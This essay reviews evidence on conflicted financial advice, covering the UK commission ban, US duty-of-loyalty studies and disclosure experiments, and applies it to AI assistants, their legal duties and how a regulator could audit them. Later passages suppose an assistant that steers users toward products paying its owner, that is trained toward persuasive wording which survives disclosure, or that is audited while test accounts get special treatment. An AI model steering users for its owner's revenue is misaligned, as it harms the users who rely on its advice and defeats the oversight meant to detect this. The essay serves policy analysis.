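Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained people to pose as clients and sent them on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some had portfolios that chased returns, moving money into whatever had recently done well, which is usually a mistake but makes money for advisers. Others held a lot of their employer's stock, which is risky, or a diversified set of cheap index funds, which is sensible. Advisers earn little from clients who keep either of these.

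Advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds. An adviser who only wanted to correct mistakes would have discouraged the return-chasing and left the index funds alone.

This fits the advisers' financial interests, but Mullainathan and colleagues didn't randomly change how advisers were paid, so the advisers may have believed what they said. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found good evidence for this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), a study of Canadian advisers' own investments. These advisers chased returns and bought expensive funds for themselves too, and continued to do so after they left the industry. Their investments trailed a suitable benchmark by about 3 percentage points a year, much like their clients' investments. Banning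 commissions wouldn't directly change the advice of someone who sincerely believes in expensive funds.

### What Britain's ban did to sales and prices

Before the ban, most British clients paid nothing upfront for advice. The company that provided the product paid the adviser a commission and recovered the money through its yearly charges. As a result, many clients thought the advice was free. After the ban, advisers had to agree a fee with the client. The ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, which also required advisers to have better qualifications and to say whether their advice was independent or restricted to certain products.

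Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), hired the consultancy Europe Economics to study the first two years of the ban. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) reports that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. Online investment platforms were also growing at the time and may have contributed. But their gradual growth doesn't explain well why the mix of products changed abruptly around the date of the ban.

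Product charges fell by at least the amount that had gone to commission, and some may have fallen further as advisers and platforms bargained for cheaper versions of funds. Advice became more expensive for at least some clients. Europe Economics could not tell whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down, so the evidence that the ban reduced bias is much stronger than the evidence that it saved people money.

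Commission declined gradually because advisers could keep receiving it on products sold before the ban. It fell from 56 percent of revenue from retail investment business in 2013 to 16 percent in 2019, according to the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020). By then advisers charged an average of 2.4 percent of the amount invested for initial advice and 0.8 percent a year for ongoing advice. A client with 150,000 pounds would pay 3,600 pounds initially and then 1,200 pounds a year, plus about 1,650 pounds a year in investment charges.

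### The conflicts that remained

The ban stopped fund companies from paying advisers to prefer one product over another, but fees created other conflicts. Among firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice, more than 90 percent of new customers paid for ongoing advice. Most firms said customers had chosen this themselves. The FCA suspected it was often the default, and worried that some people were paying for a service they didn't need.

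Clients rarely left once they had signed up. Most firms lost less than 5 percent of their regular clients to rivals each year and expected clients to stay for more than ten years. Many clients didn't know what they were paying, and services charging 1 percent a year were not noticeably different from those charging 0.5 percent. Subscription services benefit from the same inertia.

A fee based on the size of the investment also gives the adviser a reason to keep the client's money invested. If a client withdraws 50,000 pounds to pay off her mortgage, an adviser who charges 0.8 percent loses 400 pounds a year in fees.

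Most firms also charged for initial advice only if the client went ahead with the recommendation, so they earned nothing by telling someone to leave things as they were. This was especially risky for people with defined benefit pensions, which guarantee an income for life. An adviser who charged 2.4 percent would earn 7,200 pounds if a client gave up such a pension for 300,000 pounds to invest, and nothing if the client kept it. The FCA checked a sample of the advice given on these transfers in 2018 and found that 60 percent was suitable and 17 percent appeared unsuitable, while the other files lacked information. It had targeted the busiest firms, so these figures don't represent all advisers. In a broader review in 2016, it had judged 93 percent of advice suitable. In October 2020 the FCA banned most fees that depended on a pension transfer going ahead.

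An AI assistant that took no commission would have the same conflicts if its owner charged a percentage of the user's investments or charged only for completed transactions.

### The advice gap

The main complaint about the ban is that it left people with modest savings without advice. Banks, which had served many of them, largely withdrew from the market. The FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), written with the Treasury, cites a survey in which the share of firms that required a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. In another survey, 69 percent of advisers said they had turned away potential clients in the past year, most often because the clients couldn't afford the service.

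Advice is expensive mainly because it takes time. Pension advice typically took nine hours, which at the average rate of 150 pounds an hour comes to 1,350 pounds. That is 13.5 percent of a 10,000-pound pension but about half a percent of a 250,000-pound one. People without much wealth told the consumer group Which? that they would pay an average of 258 pounds for advice on investing 60,000 pounds.

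Firms had little reason to seek clients with small sums to invest. In 2019, taking on a new client and gathering the necessary information cost about 1,000 pounds. At the average initial charge of 2.4 percent, a client with 25,000 pounds would bring in 600 pounds. A firm would need a client with almost 42,000 pounds to cover the cost from the initial charge alone.

It is less clear how much of the gap the ban caused. Small clients were already expensive to serve, and the banks had other reasons to leave, including unprofitable branches and the cost of compensating customers they had sold unsuitable products to. The FCA found in 2014 that most advisers could still take on more clients, and argued that some people had learned what advice cost and decided it wasn't worth the money. They may well have been right, especially if the advice they used to get was mainly meant to sell them products.

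But people without advice may also make expensive mistakes. In 2020, 37 percent of adults with more than 10,000 pounds to invest held all of it in cash. Without a comparable figure from before 2013, we can't tell whether the ban made things worse. Ring (2016) concluded in *The retail distribution review* that the reforms had reduced commission bias but left some people's needs unmet, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

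The share of British adults who get regulated advice rose from 6 percent in 2017 to 8 percent in 2020, and the FCA put it at about 9 percent in April 2026. The typical adviser now has 150 clients with 250,000 pounds each, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Advice sector shows room for growth, says FCA* (2026).

Since 6 April 2026 British firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which is meant to reach everyone else. A firm can suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of similar customers, without fully reviewing each person's finances. Commission is generally banned here too, according to the law firm CMS's *Targeted support*, although affiliated companies may contribute payments that roughly reflect the cost. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, reports that the FCA's deputy chief executive told the BBC the service should be free.

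If the service is free, a pension company will fund it mostly from the charges on its own pensions. The company would then have an interest in which product it suggested, even though nobody received a commission. Firms must tell customers if a product costs more or less when bought through targeted support, according to Freshfields, but this doesn't show whether a competitor's product would be better.

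### What a duty of loyalty did to annuity sales

A duty of loyalty is a legal obligation to put the client's interest ahead of one's own. It leaves commissions legal but makes it risky for an adviser to recommend something worse for the client to earn one. In the United States, registered investment advisers owe clients this duty in every state, but brokers have traditionally owed it only in some, because state courts disagreed.

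*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) uses this disagreement to study sales of deferred annuities, in which an insurer takes someone's savings now and pays an income later. It compares brokers on either side of state borders. Where brokers owed a duty of loyalty, the annuities they sold had risk-adjusted returns 0.25 percentage points a year higher. If 100,000 dollars would otherwise grow at 4 percent a year, that adds about 3,600 dollars over ten years.

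Opponents of such duties say they mainly raise the cost of doing business. Higher costs could also explain the result if they drove the worst sellers out of the market. The researchers modelled both possibilities and found evidence that the duty also restrained bad advice directly. Neighbouring states may differ in other ways, but this is less of a problem when comparing areas near their shared border than when comparing, say, New York with Texas.

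In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied a federal rule. Insurers paid brokers commissions of 0 to 10 percent of the amount a client invested in a variable annuity, whose value depends on the investments inside it. Annuities with higher commissions tended to have higher expenses and draw more complaints. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the client's.

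In 2016 the Department of Labor adopted a rule that would have held brokers to a duty of loyalty when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52 percent. Insurers also made cheaper annuities more widely available, which suggests that the rule affected product design as well as brokers' recommendations. Egan and colleagues estimated that investors were better off overall, including those who knew little about finance.

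A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, before all of it had taken effect, so much of the change came from firms preparing for it. The 52 percent figure also doesn't measure how much clients gained, because some may have bought other products that had their own problems.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure costs firms less than a ban or a duty of loyalty, because they can keep the commission and still let it influence their advice. Disclosure protects clients only if they know how much to discount that advice.

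In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told some of the guessers that their adviser would earn more if they guessed high.

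| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by 4 dollars. The guessers became more sceptical, but only enough to offset 2.67 dollars of the increase, so their guesses rose by 1.33 dollars. Advisers earned more with disclosure, and the guessers earned less.

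The researchers suggested two reasons for the higher advice. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected clients to apply, or they may have felt free to mislead a client who had been warned. The participants were strangers with no reputation to lose, so the effect of disclosure is probably smaller for advisers who need clients to come back.

Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure helps. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could also pay to punish advisers.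 In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to reject it if they would have to disclose it.

Some of these findings are encouraging for AI assistants, because users can decide in private and most would probably feel less awkward ignoring a chatbot than a person. But a company that trains its assistant on completed sales could reproduce the exaggeration in the coin experiment, since training would favour wording that still persuaded users who had seen the disclosure. The most useful effect of disclosure may be the one in *Nothing to Declare*, if companies would rather give up a commission than disclose it.

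### Proposals for a duty of loyalty in AI

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty for online companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). We tell doctors and lawyers things they could use against us, and we can't easily check their work, so the law requires them to be loyal. Balkin argued that companies that collect a lot of data about their users are in a similar position and should owe those users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map app that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid the app $20.

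Balkin's duty is weaker than a doctor's, because companies could still make money from users' data and show them ads. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that this left the main problem unsolved, because directors of a typical American company already owe a duty to its shareholders. If the company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling ads, loyalty to users would often require it to earn less. They expected courts either to interpret the new duty so narrowly that it changed little or to force directors to serve two groups with opposed interests. They also worried that the idea would distract from stronger measures, such as limiting companies' size or banning some business models.

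Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority. He seems right about the law, but Khan and Pozen's practical objection is stronger, because a company that profits from disloyalty will keep looking for forms of it that a court can't detect.

The British ban avoided much of this difficulty by removing the payment instead of asking firms to resist it. The ban didn't ruin the firms, and average revenue per adviser rose by 21 percent between 2016 and 2019. But these firms could charge their clients directly. An AI provider with hundreds of millions of free users would find that much harder, and a ban on advertising or commissions could create a similar advice gap.

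Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest transparent and puts users' interests first. They suggest criteria for judging loyalty and discuss ways to encourage it, from market pressure to strict regulation. They also argue that loyalty could be a selling point. That is plausible where users can recognise it, but people won't pay more to avoid disloyalty they can't see, and most participants in the sponsored-book experiment noticed no steering.

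Lawmakers have mostly chosen narrower rules. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans might cover an assistant that talks someone in financial trouble into a ruinous loan, but probably not one that routinely recommends hotels that cost 30 euros too much.

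The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and missing warnings. These product liability claims require an injury, whereas a financial adviser can breach a duty of loyalty by giving self-interested advice even if it turns out well.

The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, is closer to Balkin's proposal. It would forbid online companies to use personal data to benefit themselves at a user's expense if this causes foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. A small loss might not count as material, even if millions of users each suffered it.

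### What a regulator would need to see

Egan and colleagues could measure disloyalty because they had data on each annuity's expenses, the broker's commission, and the number of sales. To enforce a duty of loyalty on an AI assistant, a regulator would need similar records of what the assistant recommended, which alternatives it could have offered, and what the company stood to earn from each.

The clearest violation would be a recommendation that is worse for the user in some respect and better in none, such as the same flight at a higher price. If the assistant makes such recommendations mostly when they pay the company more, the regulator doesn't need to know anyone's intentions. Hotels and laptops are harder to judge because people value different things, and there may be no agreed alternative to compare with an AI companion's reply to a lonely user.

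A regulator could also test the assistant as Mullainathan and colleagues tested advisers, and far more cheaply. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain hotel 50 percent of the time when the hotel pays no commission and 53 percent when it does. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a regulator would need about 4,400 conversations with the commission and as many without. Using human actors for that many conversations would be impractical, but a regulator could easily use simulated customers, provided the company gives it the same version that the public uses and doesn't treat the test accounts differently.

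Such a test can miss a preference that the assistant acquired in training, as can a comparison of ChatGPT accounts with and without ads. The regulator would therefore have to know which signals the company rewarded in training, and might need to compare the assistant with a version that was not rewarded for revenue.

Companies would object that these records contain trade secrets and users' private conversations. The regulator could examine training records confidentially and use simulated customers for most of its tests, which would reveal no one's conversations. It would still need some real conversations to check whether an assistant that treats simulated customers well also treats real people well when they are frightened or confused.
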